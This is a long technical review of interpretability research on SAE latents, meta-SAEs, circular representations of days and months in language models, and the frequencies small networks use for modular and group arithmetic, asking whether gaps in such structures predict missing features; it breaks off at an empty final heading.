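The meta-SAE was applied to a dictionary of 49,152 latents for GPT-2 small, a language model with 768-dimensional activations. It had 2,304 meta-latents and used four per latent on average. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with E. In a test of whether such descriptions are meaningful, a language model was given the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked to pick the latent from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

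Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues (2024), who introduced the method in *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, also found that a latent for the word "talk" split into seven when the dictionary grew from 24,576 latents to 49,152. Most of the seven combined a part for speaking with a part for how the word was used. For example, one was for "talk" as a noun, another for "talk" at the start of a sentence and another for "talking" as in "talking point". If other verbs split the same way, verbs and uses would make a grid much like the one for colours and shapes. The latents nearest to the Einstein latent, such as those for physics and for famous scientists, had cosines of 0.43 to 0.50 with it, far above chance and about what one would expect if they shared half their content with it.

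A combination of meta-latents with no matching latent is usually weak evidence of a missing feature. There are about 1.2 trillion ways to choose four meta-latents from 2,304, and the dictionary has fewer than 50,000 latents, so nearly every combination is empty. Most, such as rugby, electricity and French place names, are empty for no interesting reason. A gap would only be informative in a small grid whose other cells are mostly full, like the hypothetical grid of verbs and uses.

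The predicted position would also be imprecise. The meta-SAE explains 55% of the variance in the latents' vectors, so a typical reconstruction is about 42 degrees from the true vector, measured from the dictionary's average. Those figures are for latents it was trained on, and for an empty cell a researcher would also have to guess the strengths $g_{ik}$. Science, fame and Germany would fit Max Planck as well as Einstein, and Bussmann and colleagues point out that the part of the Einstein latent left over from the sum may represent something specific to Einstein.

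### Whose grid is it?

A combination latent can be a product of the SAE, in which case an empty cell may reflect the SAE's training more than the network. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) illustrates this with pets. With two latents, an SAE can learn "pet and cat" and "pet and dog", and no latent is active for both animals. With three, it can learn "pet", "cat" and "dog" separately. The combinations appeared only because the smaller dictionary had too few latents to represent each part separately. In the example of coloured shapes, the larger dictionary has the combinations, so a researcher can't predict from size alone whether an SAE will learn combinations or parts.

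Training can also be designed to remove combinations. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) trained an SAE and a meta-SAE together and penalised the SAE for every latent that the meta-SAE could easily rebuild from parts. On GPT-2 large, latents then fired together 7.5% less, by a measure that corrects for how often each one fires, and a language model's descriptions of them became somewhat more accurate. A latent for the word "too" split into one for "excessively" and one for "also". With the heaviest penalty, though, reconstruction became much worse and latents fired together more than before. Levinson interprets this to mean that some of the shared geometry reflects real structure in the data, and that forcing latents apart does harm. If that is right, part of the grid is a property of the network, but nobody has shown which part.

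There is also a theoretical reason not to expect exact grids. In *Exact semantic readout from compressed vector representations*, Quigley (2026) studies when a fixed linear formula can return exactly 1 or 0 for each yes-or-no property of a set of items. In a space with only the minimum number of dimensions this requires, items whose properties differ in the same way must form exact parallelograms. With word2vec and GloVe vectors, a threshold could separate most properties, but no linear formula returned exactly 1 and 0 for any of them, so the result does not require their parallelograms to be exact.

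### Has anyone looked in the empty cells?

Searches of the research literature in December 2026 found no study that predicted a fourth SAE latent from three others and then located it, and no replication of the crystal search. Much of this work first appears on forums and blogs, so an attempt could exist there. The two papers on meta-SAEs decompose existing latents, and *MetaSAEs* tries to make latents harder to decompose. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) searches without labels for structure among latents, but it groups latents that fire together and does not look for parallelograms.

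Bussmann and colleagues came closest to testing an empty cell when they steered GPT-2 small with a mixture of two cities. They removed three parts from the latent for Tokyo, including "references to Japan", and added one part of the latent for Paris, associated with Romance languages. The model's top predictions for Tokyo's language and currency became French and the euro, but its predictions for the country and continent remained Japan and Asia. No such city exists, and the mixed vector was not a latent in the dictionary. But the researchers had tried every combination of the two cities' parts, and only some worked. One of the parts that moved Tokyo to France was related to words containing "-us", which they found an unsatisfying explanation. As with function vectors, a sensible effect on the output doesn't show that the network has a feature there.

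Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, ran a proper held-out test on a grid of words and grammatical roles. Their sentences all had the form "the doctor will help the student", with 77 occupations and 5 verbs. They described a sentence's activation *h* by giving each word a vector $f_i$ and each role a vector $r_i$, multiplying the two into a table of numbers, and adding the tables:

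$$h \approx W\,\mathrm{vec}\Big(\sum_i f_i\,r_i^\top\Big) + b$$

The matrix *W* turns the table into an activation. Because a word keeps the same $f_i$ in every role, the formula gives a vector for "professor as subject" even if professors were only ever objects in the training sentences. Zhang and McCoy left out seven occupations as subjects and seven others as objects, then predicted the vectors of sentences with those combinations. Across three sentence-embedding models, the average $R^2$ was 0.951, compared with 0.973 for new sentences without a left-out combination.

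Most of each test sentence was familiar, so the first figure overstates how accurate the prediction was for the unfamiliar part. If the subject accounts for a third of the variance, the extra error is about 6% of the subject's share, so the prediction is still accurate. This accuracy is more impressive because the formula doesn't guarantee it. The word and role vectors had enough dimensions for *W* to give every combination an arbitrary vector, so the accuracy must come from structure that training found in the embeddings.

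Zhang and McCoy also used the formula to build an SAE with one latent for each of the 159 combinations of word and role, and nearly all of these latents were more active when their combination was present. This method can construct the latent for an empty cell without first observing it. But they chose the words and roles themselves, and the models could read every combination, so no cell was empty in the network. They also trained ordinary SAEs on the same sentences. Checking whether each of the 159 predicted vectors matched a latent in those SAEs would have been a small version of the missing search.

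Anyone who tries it will have to decide what counts as a match. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) lists four things to compare: the latents' directions, the inputs that activate them, their effects on the output, and their descriptions in words. These comparisons can give conflicting results, and one feature may be spread over several latents.

A second dictionary would be a good place to look for the missing features. The research group EleutherAI independently trained two SAEs on the same layer of a small language model and counted a latent as shared if its closest partner in the other SAE had a cosine above 0.7. Only 53% were shared, so many corners that are empty in one dictionary may be filled in another. A researcher could predict vectors for a few hundred empty corners and count how many match latents in the second dictionary, using a search around the known corner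 *c* alone as the baseline.

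## Days and months: circles and the space between their points

The search for crystals grouped the differences between latents and found mostly noise, but grouping the latents themselves has worked better. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports clusters of latents that trace out circles, with the days of the week or the months of the year in calendar order. The weekday circle has since become the standard example of a representation manifold.

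Such a circle could have a gap where one of the days is missing. It could also have gaps between neighbouring days, if the circle represents time continuously and the seven days are only its named points.

### Finding the circles

Engels and colleagues looked for features that need more than one dimension. They excluded pairs of coordinates that vary independently, because each coordinate could be a feature by itself. They also excluded sets of directions of which only one is active at a time, such as one direction for each breed of dog. A circle qualifies because its coordinates depend on each other (a point at the far right can't also be at the top) and its points don't bunch along any one line.

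As with the curve detectors, an SAE tends to cover a circle with many latents, each active on a short arc. Neighbouring latents point in similar directions, so the circle should show up in the dictionary as a cluster.

For GPT-2 small, the researchers sorted about 25,000 latents from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters by the angles between them. They rebuilt the activations from one cluster's latents at a time and projected the results onto planes defined by the directions of greatest variance. They then gave each plane two scores:

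$$S=\min_{\text{rotations}} I(a;b), \qquad M=\max_{v,c}\;P\big(|v\cdot f+c|<\epsilon\,\sigma_{v,c}\big)$$

$S$ is the smallest mutual information between the plane's two coordinates $a$ and $b$ over all rotations of the axes. $M$ is the largest share of the points $f$ that fit into a narrow band around a straight line. The band contains the points where $|v\cdot f+c|<\epsilon\,\sigma_{v,c}$, with $\sigma_{v,c}$ the typical size of $v\cdot f+c$ and $\epsilon=0.1$. A circle has a high $S$ and a low $M$, so the researchers ranked the clusters by $S(1-M)$.

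They also looked through plots of about 500 clusters by hand and picked out three circles, for the days, the months and the years of the twentieth century. These ranked 9th, 28th and 15th of the 1,000 clusters, though a different way of combining the two scores put the months 105th. The scores narrow the search, but a person still has to look at the plots to recognise a circle.

In Mistral 7B, a larger language model, the researchers inspected about 2,000 of roughly 2,700 clusters and found the days and months again, but no other clear case. They write that it is unclear why they found no others. They may have failed to recognise some of the high-scoring clusters, the clustering may have been too weak, or most such features may need more than two dimensions. In any of these cases, the network would have features that the catalogue lacks. Alternatively, few such features may exist.

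### Steering around the circle

To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions correctly. Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143 right. GPT-2 small also has the circles but got only 8 and 10 right, so having a circle does not mean a model can calculate with it.

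The researchers gave each day $\alpha$, numbered from 0 to 6, a point on a circle:

$$\text{circle}(\alpha)=\big(\cos\tfrac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\;\sin\tfrac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\big)$$

They trained a linear probe to map activations at the day's name to these points. To change Monday to Thursday, they moved the activation to Thursday's point in the probe's plane, set everything outside that plane to its average, and ran the rest of the model. In the early layers of Mistral and Llama, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a question about Thursday. The effect was clearest for the days of the week.

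They also tried points off the circle, at many angles and distances from the centre. In Mistral, the angle largely determined the answer.

In layer 8, the plane found from the SAE clusters worked nearly as well as one chosen with labelled prompts. The researchers measured success by the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the new one, so a negative number means the new answer scored higher. The average was −2.01 with the SAE's plane and −2.58 with the labelled one. When they reused both planes in layer 6, the SAE's plane gave −2.32, but the labelled one gave 0.03. The SAE plane's success is good evidence that the circle is part of the network's own representation, because the SAE was trained without any information about the calendar.

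### Removing Thursday

Seven days evenly spaced around a circle are 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees apart. If Thursday is missing, the gap from Wednesday to Friday is about 102.9 degrees. Someone who had only the other six vectors would see five steps of one size and one step twice as large, and could infer that exactly one item is missing.

Circles in real models are less regular. *Spokes, Not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) measured angles of 44 to 60 degrees between consecutive days in Llama 3.1 8B. Even so, removing any day would leave a gap of at least 88 degrees, well above the 60-degree maximum between consecutive days.

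To predict the missing vector, a researcher would fit a centre $c$ and two directions $e_1$ and $e_2$ to the six known days:

$$v_d = c+\cos\!\big(\tfrac{2\pi d}{7}\big)\,e_1+\sin\!\big(\tfrac{2\pi d}{7}\big)\,e_2$$

With Monday as day 0, Thursday is day 3. Averaging the vectors for Wednesday and Friday would be a poor substitute, because their midpoint is only 62% of the circle's radius from the centre. If the predicted Thursday vector replaces Monday's in "Two days from Monday is", the model should answer Saturday.

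The main experiments on the weekday circle do not include this test. Engels and colleagues came close by steering with calculated positions, but they had trained the probe on all seven days. Gupta and colleagues fitted a curve through all seven days, as did Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*.

The closest example is in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) left May out when they calculated the main axes for the months in a set of word vectors, but they did so because "May" is also a common verb, which pulls its single vector out of place. A search around May's expected position might therefore miss it, even though the vocabulary contains the word. Language models can use context to separate the two meanings.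 In Gemma 2 2B, the circle of months becomes rounder from layer to layer when the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month.

Removing Thursday is an easy test because the week is a closed set. The calendar gives the number of days, their order and the name of the missing one, and each day is a common word with plenty of examples. Neither Mendeleev nor the researchers who saw empty arcs among the curve detectors had any of these advantages.

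An invented cycle would be a harder test. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to the points of a 9 × 9 cylinder and gave a language model long sequences made by stepping at random between neighbouring points. The model's activations for these words took on the layout of the cylinder. A researcher could leave one point out of the sequences, so that the model never encountered it, and check whether the activations for the other words still left a gap where it belonged.

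### Evidence for a continuous ring

No day is missing from the arcs between neighbouring days, but the arcs may not be empty. If the circle works like a clock face, a point between Tuesday and Wednesday could represent late Tuesday, and every arc would be full of unnamed values. The arcs are empty if the model has only seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

Engels and colleagues found some support for the first view. They gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and plotted the activations at layer 30. The early versions lay slightly towards the previous day and the late versions slightly towards the next.

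Mistral's circles also contain words other than days and months. The activation for "weekend" falls between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" falls between December and January, so the arc between two neighbouring points can be occupied. But "weekend" might be there only because the model represents it as a mixture of Saturday and Sunday. The midpoint between two neighbouring days lies at about 90% of the circle's radius, so on a plot a mixture would look much like a point on the circle.

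Wurgaft and colleagues made a stronger case by comparing the activations with the model's answers. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and averaged the layer 28 activations for each correct answer. Then they drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They drew a second curve through the model's average output probabilities, with the distance between two outputs $p$ and $q$ defined as

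$$d(p,q)=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\lVert\sqrt{p}-\sqrt{q}\,\rVert$$

The outputs form a loop too, because the model gives most of the probability to one day and most of the rest to its neighbours. Distances along the two curves correlated at 0.99 for days and 0.89 for months. With straight-line distances between the activations instead, the correlations fell to 0.89 and 0.53.

The researchers then moved the activation along the curve in 50 small steps. The probability passed smoothly from Monday to Tuesday, then to Wednesday and Thursday. When they moved it in a straight line instead, the probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and the outputs strayed almost three times as far from the second curve. They also searched for activations that would produce the outputs on the second curve. For weekdays, these activations followed the first curve with an $R^2$ of 0.77, compared with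 0.42 for a straight line.

This is good evidence that the order of the days around the circle affects the answer, but weaker evidence that the arcs between them represent anything. The researchers chose the shape of the curve between the seven averages. The second curve represents an output as probabilities for the seven day names and everything else, so a point halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday can only appear as probability split between those two days.

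### Seven spokes

Gupta and colleagues looked for evidence that the model uses the arcs. They drew a smooth curve through the seven averages as before, but steered much earlier in the network, where many later layers could still respond to the change.

The researchers first tested how sensitive the output was to movement around the ring. Earlier studies had found that the activations a network normally produces tend to lie in stable regions, where a small change has little effect on later layers. If the ring is continuous, the arcs between days should be as stable as the days themselves. The researchers used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" and moved the layer 2 activation around the ring in equal steps. The output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days, so a graph of the total change looked like a staircase.

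They measured the same effect with the Jacobian, which records how much each number in the layer 28 activation changes when each number in the layer 2 activation changes slightly. Its overall size had a minimum at each of the seven days. These minima extended inwards and outwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel. The next table gives the sensitivity between days divided by the sensitivity at the days, for small changes in different directions.

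| Direction of the change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, at right angles to the ring's space | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

In Llama and Mistral, the pattern is strong for movement along the ring and much weaker in other directions. GPT-2 XL does not have the pattern.

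Steering at layer 28 gave a smooth response, as Wurgaft and colleagues had found. Gupta and colleagues explain that a change made so late passes almost directly into the output probabilities, before later layers can move it towards a particular day. When they steered at the day's name in layer 2 on the same arithmetic questions, the response was a staircase again. The two sets of measurements therefore agree, and the dispute is over how much one can infer from a smooth response near the output.

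The second test examined whether an arc of the weekday circle might represent time of day. If it did, 360 degrees would cover 168 hours, at about 2.1 degrees per hour, and midnight would be nearly 26 degrees from noon. Gupta and colleagues used sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}" with 22 clock times. Early times shifted the activation towards the previous day and late times towards the next, as in the experiment by Engels and colleagues, but never by more than 6.3 degrees. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. About 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the circle.

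The model also did not use the small shift. The researchers took prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation for Wednesday up to halfway towards a neighbouring day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A change of the same size in the direction that separates "late" from "early", with the part along the ring removed, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. This is their most convincing result, because it shows where the model represents the time of day as well as where it does not.

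Another possibility was that the arcs represent uncertainty between two days. The researchers wrote sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and varied how strongly the wording favoured each day. As the wording became more even, the activations moved inwards along one day's spoke instead of around the ring. At an even split, they were 21 to 27% closer to the centre than when the sentence confidently named one day. Once the wording favoured the other day, 76 to 95% of the activations lay along that day's spoke. Five other ways of expressing doubt gave the same pattern. However, the arcs in question lie between neighbouring days, whose spokes are too close together for the two groups to separate cleanly.

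For the third test, Gupta and colleagues took 49,678 excerpts from web pages, each 16 tokens long and ending in the name of a day. They used about a third of them to find the weekday plane and analysed the rest. At first the arcs between days looked well filled, because the typical scatter around each day was 0.65 times the ring's radius and neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. To find the source of the scatter, the researchers replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six. Each context moved all seven days in much the same direction, so they subtracted that context's average over the seven days. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, leaving seven distinct clusters.

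Every excerpt ended in the name of a day, so this test could not find other words, such as "weekend", that belong in the arcs.

Gupta and colleagues do not think the circle is spurious, but they note several limits to their results. Low sensitivity may not reliably show that the network normally produces an activation, and the high sensitivity between days could come partly from the way they drew the curve. The scores for the day names also account for much of the sensitivity pattern, although the seven peaks remained when the researchers excluded those words from the output. They studied only the week, which is made up of discrete days, and a continuous concept such as colour might behave differently.

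Their evidence makes seven states more likely than a continuous ring, so a smooth curve through known points does not imply that there are missing features between them. The empty arcs among the curve detectors were different because a curve in an image can have any orientation.

### The model adds in base ten

A model could work out three days after Wednesday by starting at Wednesday and moving three sevenths of the way around the circle. Small networks trained only on this kind of arithmetic calculate with circles, and Engels and colleagues thought that larger models might too. If so, the layer that calculates the answer should contain a feature that repeats every seven days, and a similar one that repeats every twelve months.

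*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B instead uses the same addition for days, months, hours and plain numbers. When asked what month is six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and later converts 14 to February.

The evidence comes from copying parts of activations from one prompt to another. Feucht and colleagues located small subspaces that hold the starting month, the number to add and the result. The model combines the first two in layer 18. When the researchers copied the result from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, about as often as it answers such questions correctly without the intervention. Copying the result from "six months after August" into an addition problem made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. The copied result also distinguished 3 from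 15, although both correspond to March.

28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, perform most of this computation. Switching them off reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. They respond in cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers, and not in cycles of 7 or 12. Other studies have found the same periods in how models represent numbers, sometimes as a helix.

The weekday circle was present at the day's name throughout the network. At the end of the question, where the model produces its answer, the researchers could not reliably find a circle until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the addition. This fits the steering results of Engels and colleagues, who changed the activation at the day's name. The model can use the circle to identify the day in the question without using it to do the addition.

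The predicted features with periods of 7 and 12 were missing from layer 18, even though the circle that suggested them was real. The prediction failed because it extended a regularity in how the model represents days to how the model adds. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that count forwards, so another model might still add by rotating around the circle.

### Why text produces circles

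Karkada and colleagues derive the circles from how often words appear together, which could explain them even if they are not there for arithmetic. Their theory is closely related to the one that explains parallelograms by yes-or-no attributes, but it deals with attributes that vary continuously, such as the time of year.

Suppose the PMI of two months depends only on how far apart they are in the calendar, so that January goes with February as strongly as June goes with July. In a table of these values, each row is then the row above it shifted by one place. Whatever the exact numbers are, the main patterns in such a table are waves. One wave rises and falls once a year, the next twice a year, and so on, and each comes in a sine and a cosine version. Word vectors keep the strongest patterns. For word $i$ of $N$, this gives

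$$w_i \propto \big(a_1\cos\tfrac{2\pi i}{N},\;a_1\sin\tfrac{2\pi i}{N},\;a_2\cos\tfrac{4\pi i}{N},\;a_2\sin\tfrac{4\pi i}{N},\dots\big)$$

The first two coordinates make a circle, and the others add ripples. Karkada and colleagues found that the association between months falls off roughly exponentially with the time between them. In that case

$$a_n^2 \propto \frac{1}{1+\pi^2\sigma^2n^2}$$

where $\sigma$ describes how far the association reaches. The predicted shapes closely matched word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the activations of Gemma 2 2B.

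This formula also implies that a plain circle can predict only part of a vector. For a long cycle of words, the first wave accounts for at most 61% of the variance, whatever $\sigma$ is. A vector placed perfectly on the circle would still lack the ripples from the faster waves, which account for the remaining 39% or more. To predict the whole vector for a missing month, a researcher would have to fit those waves too.

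Like the pairs in word analogies, the months do not need to appear together for their vectors to form the right pattern. Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia counts, and the word vectors still formed a circle in the right order. The months' co-occurrences with the many other seasonal words, such as "ski" and "beach", keep them in order. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but number words, which have no season, were not.

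On this account, a word's position depends on the time of year when people use it, not on how many other words share the circle. If English had no word for May, the other eleven months should stay where they are and leave a gap in the model's circle, instead of spreading out evenly. The gap would correctly show where the missing word belongs, even to someone who didn't know that there are twelve months.

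Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, reached a similar explanation using a different method. They trained a small autoencoder to compress and then rebuild lists, each recording which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage from Wikipedia. Words that occur together can help rebuild one another, so "December" provides some evidence for "Christmas". The months formed a circle, with "Christmas" and "summer" next to the months they go with.

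The circle depended on how much the network had to compress. As Prieto and colleagues gave the network more dimensions, the months became nearly perpendicular to each other and the circle disappeared, while the Roman numerals still lay in order. A network can therefore represent every member of a cycle without arranging them in a circle if it has enough dimensions to keep them apart. This might be one reason Engels and colleagues found so few circles, although they do not suggest it.

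### Seasons, hours, colours and compass points

The theory gives a rough test for other cycles. Their words should form a circle if neighbours occur together more often than words on opposite sides, and if the strength of the association between two words depends mainly on how far apart they are in the cycle. A researcher could check both conditions by counting how often the words occur together in text, before looking inside any network.

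Seasons seem to join the circle of months instead of forming their own. They appear among the months in both Mistral and the autoencoder of Prieto and colleagues. The theory predicts this because "winter" and "January" depend on the same underlying time of year.

With only four items, the condition about neighbours becomes exact. Let $C_1$ be the PMI of neighbours and $C_2$ the PMI of opposites. The wave that makes a circle is stronger than the one that alternates from item to item only if

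$$C_1 > C_2$$

Compass points could easily fail this test. People often write "north and south" or "east and west", which raises $C_2$. If $C_2$ exceeded $C_1$, the strongest pattern would put north and south together on one side and east and west on the other. Phrases such as "north and east" raise $C_1$, so the outcome depends on the counts.

The closest evidence on compass directions comes from a small network that Prieto and colleagues trained to tell which way one American city lies from another, such as north-west. The network learned something like a map, and a linear probe trained on some of the cities located the rest with an $R^2$ of 0.98. No two cities appeared together more than once, so word statistics cannot explain the map. The researchers conclude that the network learned the coordinates because the task required them. A network may therefore represent directions as straight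 axes on a map without arranging the direction words in a circle.

The evidence for hours is mixed. Feucht and colleagues included 24-hour times among their tasks and recovered a circle at the position of the starting time. But they gave the probe each item's target position, which is easier than finding a circle without labels. In the sentences that Gupta and colleagues used, the strongest pattern among clock times was a single direction, more like a line from early to late.

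Colour is another naturally circular concept. Karkada and colleagues cite *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) among the studies that found hues arranged around a circle. Hue is continuous, so there may be real features between the colours that have common names. Gupta and colleagues suggest testing colour next.

A loop can also appear where there is no cycle. Engels and colleagues found the years of the twentieth century arranged in a circle in GPT-2, but 1999 does not lead back to 1900. The theory of Karkada and colleagues also explains this. The slowest waves bend a sequence with two ends into an open loop, which can look like most of a circle. Anyone who mistook it for a complete circle would wrongly predict missing years between 1999 and 1900.

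## Numbers and modular arithmetic: series with members that are absent

For some tasks, mathematicians have proved exactly which members a family can have. Researchers therefore know every slot before they look inside a network, whereas nobody can list in advance everything a language model might place on a circle of weekdays. Small networks trained on these tasks often learn only a few of the members, so most slots are empty in the model even though the rule is correct.

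### Adding on several circles

The best-known example is addition modulo 113. It works like a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, so 60 + 70 is 17 instead of 130. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the networks behind most language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The transformer soon memorised these, but it needed about 10,000 passes through the data to get nearly all the other sums right.

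The trained network adds by rotation. For a frequency *k*, it places each number *a* on a circle at the angle $2\pi k a/113$. At frequency 1, the numbers go around the circle once in order. At frequency 14, they go around 14 times, so 60 lies at 156 degrees and 70 at 242 degrees. These angles add up to 398 degrees, which is the same as 38 degrees, the angle for 17.

The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, and multiplies and combines them to get the cosine and sine of the sum. It then gives every possible answer *c* a score, with a positive weight $\alpha_k$ for each frequency:

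$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_k \alpha_k\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\Big)$$

Every cosine equals 1 when *c* is correct. A single circle would pick out the right answer only narrowly. At frequency 14, for example, 25 is just 3 degrees away from 17. At frequency 35 it is almost opposite, so adding the two cosines separates them. This is how three candidates for 60 + 70 compare at the five frequencies that the network uses, with equal weights:

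| Candidate | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

No wrong answer does better than 33.

### Five frequencies out of 56

Frequencies *k* and 113 − *k* go around the circle in opposite directions and have the same cosines, so there are 56 different frequencies. A feature could exist at each one, and the formula specifies exactly what it would do.

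Nanda and colleagues checked all 56 frequencies. A Fourier transform of the network's weights, which measures how much of each frequency they contain, showed six in the vectors for the input numbers. Only five of them played a significant part later in the network. When the researchers removed one frequency at a time from the output, removing any of the five did serious damage, and removing any other did none. When they removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%. The other frequencies are therefore clearly absent from the model rather than missed by the search.

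Someone who had found four of the five frequencies and expected all the others to exist would have made 52 predictions, of which one would have been right. The researchers repeated the training with four other random seeds, which set the network's initial weights. Over the five runs, the networks used 20 of 280 slots, or 7%. Mendeleev's success rate was much higher, at least 40%.

The frequencies also differed from run to run. Three of them (31, 42 and 52) appeared in two runs each, about as many repeats as random choice would produce. Nothing in the task favours one frequency. Multiplying every number by 3, modulo 113, keeps all the sums correct but turns a wave of frequency 1 into a wave of frequency 3. Because 113 is prime, some multiplier turns any frequency into any other. The network starts with a random vector for each number, so the choice can only depend on accidents, such as the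 initial weights and which sums are in the training data.

The number of frequencies a network needs is easier to predict. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), on the order of log *n* randomly chosen frequencies are enough to separate right from wrong answers modulo *n*. The natural logarithm of 113 is 4.7, which is close to five, but the match is partly luck because the result describes how the number of frequencies grows with *n*. The result does explain why a network can leave most slots empty.

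### Shuffles and other groups

The rotations that add numbers modulo 113 form a group, as do those in Gorton's crosscoder. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards also form a group, since one shuffle followed by another has the same effect as a single shuffle. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks to take two members of a group and output the single member that has the same effect as applying one after the other.

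A *representation* of a group replaces each member with a matrix, a square table of numbers, so that multiplying the matrices has the same effect as combining the members. It is *irreducible* if it doesn't split into smaller, independent representations. For addition modulo 113, each frequency is an irreducible representation made of 2 × 2 rotation matrices. For shuffles, the simplest useful one is "sign", which gives a shuffle +1 if an even number of swaps produces it and −1 if an odd number does.

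Every finite group has a fixed list of irreducible representations, and there is a check that the list is complete. For shuffles of five cards, the squares of the matrix sizes must add up to the number of shuffles:

$$1^2+1^2+4^2+4^2+5^2+5^2+6^2=120$$

One of these representations assigns 1 to every shuffle and so carries no information, which leaves six slots. Mendeleev had no such check, so he could miss the noble gases entirely.

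Chughtai and colleagues used two architectures, a plain network with one hidden layer and a transformer, and trained each on seven groups with four seeds. The next table shows the smallest and largest number of representations the networks learned.

| Task | Slots | Plain network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | 56 | 10–15 | 3–4 |
| Addition modulo 118 | 59 | 11–12 | 3–5 |
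| Symmetries of a 59-sided polygon | 30 | 9–12 | 3–5 |
| Symmetries of a 61-sided polygon | 31 | 11–15 | 3–9 |
| Shuffles of six cards | 10 | 3–5 | 1–2 |
| Shuffles of five cards | 6 | 2–4 | 2 |
| Even shuffles of five cards | 4 | 3–4 | 1–3 |

The transformers generally filled fewer slots, even though they had more parameters. For the two groups with the fewest slots, it is easy to see which representations the networks learned:

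| Group | Representation | Matrix size | Plain networks (of 4) | Transformers (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All shuffles of five | Sign | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| | Standard | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| | Standard times sign | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| | First of size 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| | Second of size 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| | Size 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Even shuffles of five | First of size 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| | Second of size 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
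| | Standard | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| | Size 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

In a larger set of 50 plain networks trained on all shuffles of five, sign and standard were again the most common, and no network learned the representation of size 6. *A short replication of Bilal Chughtai's paper "A Toy Model of Universality"* confirmed that both the choice of representations and their number vary between seeds. (Other researchers later argued that networks trained on this task use a different algorithm, so how they use the representations is still in dispute.)

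Chughtai and colleagues expected networks to prefer small representations, which should be easier to learn. This is partly true, since every network trained on all shuffles of five items learned the sign representation and none learned the largest, which has size 6. But size can't explain why the plain networks preferred standard to standard times sign, which is equally large and gives better performance for the same total weight. Whether a network learns a representation also depends heavily on the task. If we keep only the even shuffles, the representation of size 6 splits into two of size 3, and most networks learned both.

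The researchers suggest that a "periodic table" of universal features might exist for real tasks, like the list of representations here. Their results show that even a complete and correct table would poorly predict what a particular network contains.

### A pattern in the plain networks

The published lists of frequencies contain one regularity that could have predicted filled slots. In the plain networks trained on addition modulo 113, 27 of the 49 learned frequencies have a double that the same network also learned. For example, one network learned 7, 22, 24, 25 and 36, and also 14, 44, 48, 50 and 41 (the double of 36 is 72, which is the same slot as 41). Random choice would give about 10. The pattern also holds for addition modulo 118, where the count is 24 of 44 and chance would give about 8.

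The likely cause is the ReLU function in each neuron, which cuts off the negative half of a wave. The resulting wave contains double the original frequency. Someone who knew one frequency in these networks could predict its double and be right 55% of the time. However, many of the doubles may be weak by-products, because a frequency's correlation with the output scores only had to exceed 0.005 for it to count as learned. The rule also fails for the transformers, none of which learned a frequency together with its double on either task.

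### Predicting frequencies from the initial weights

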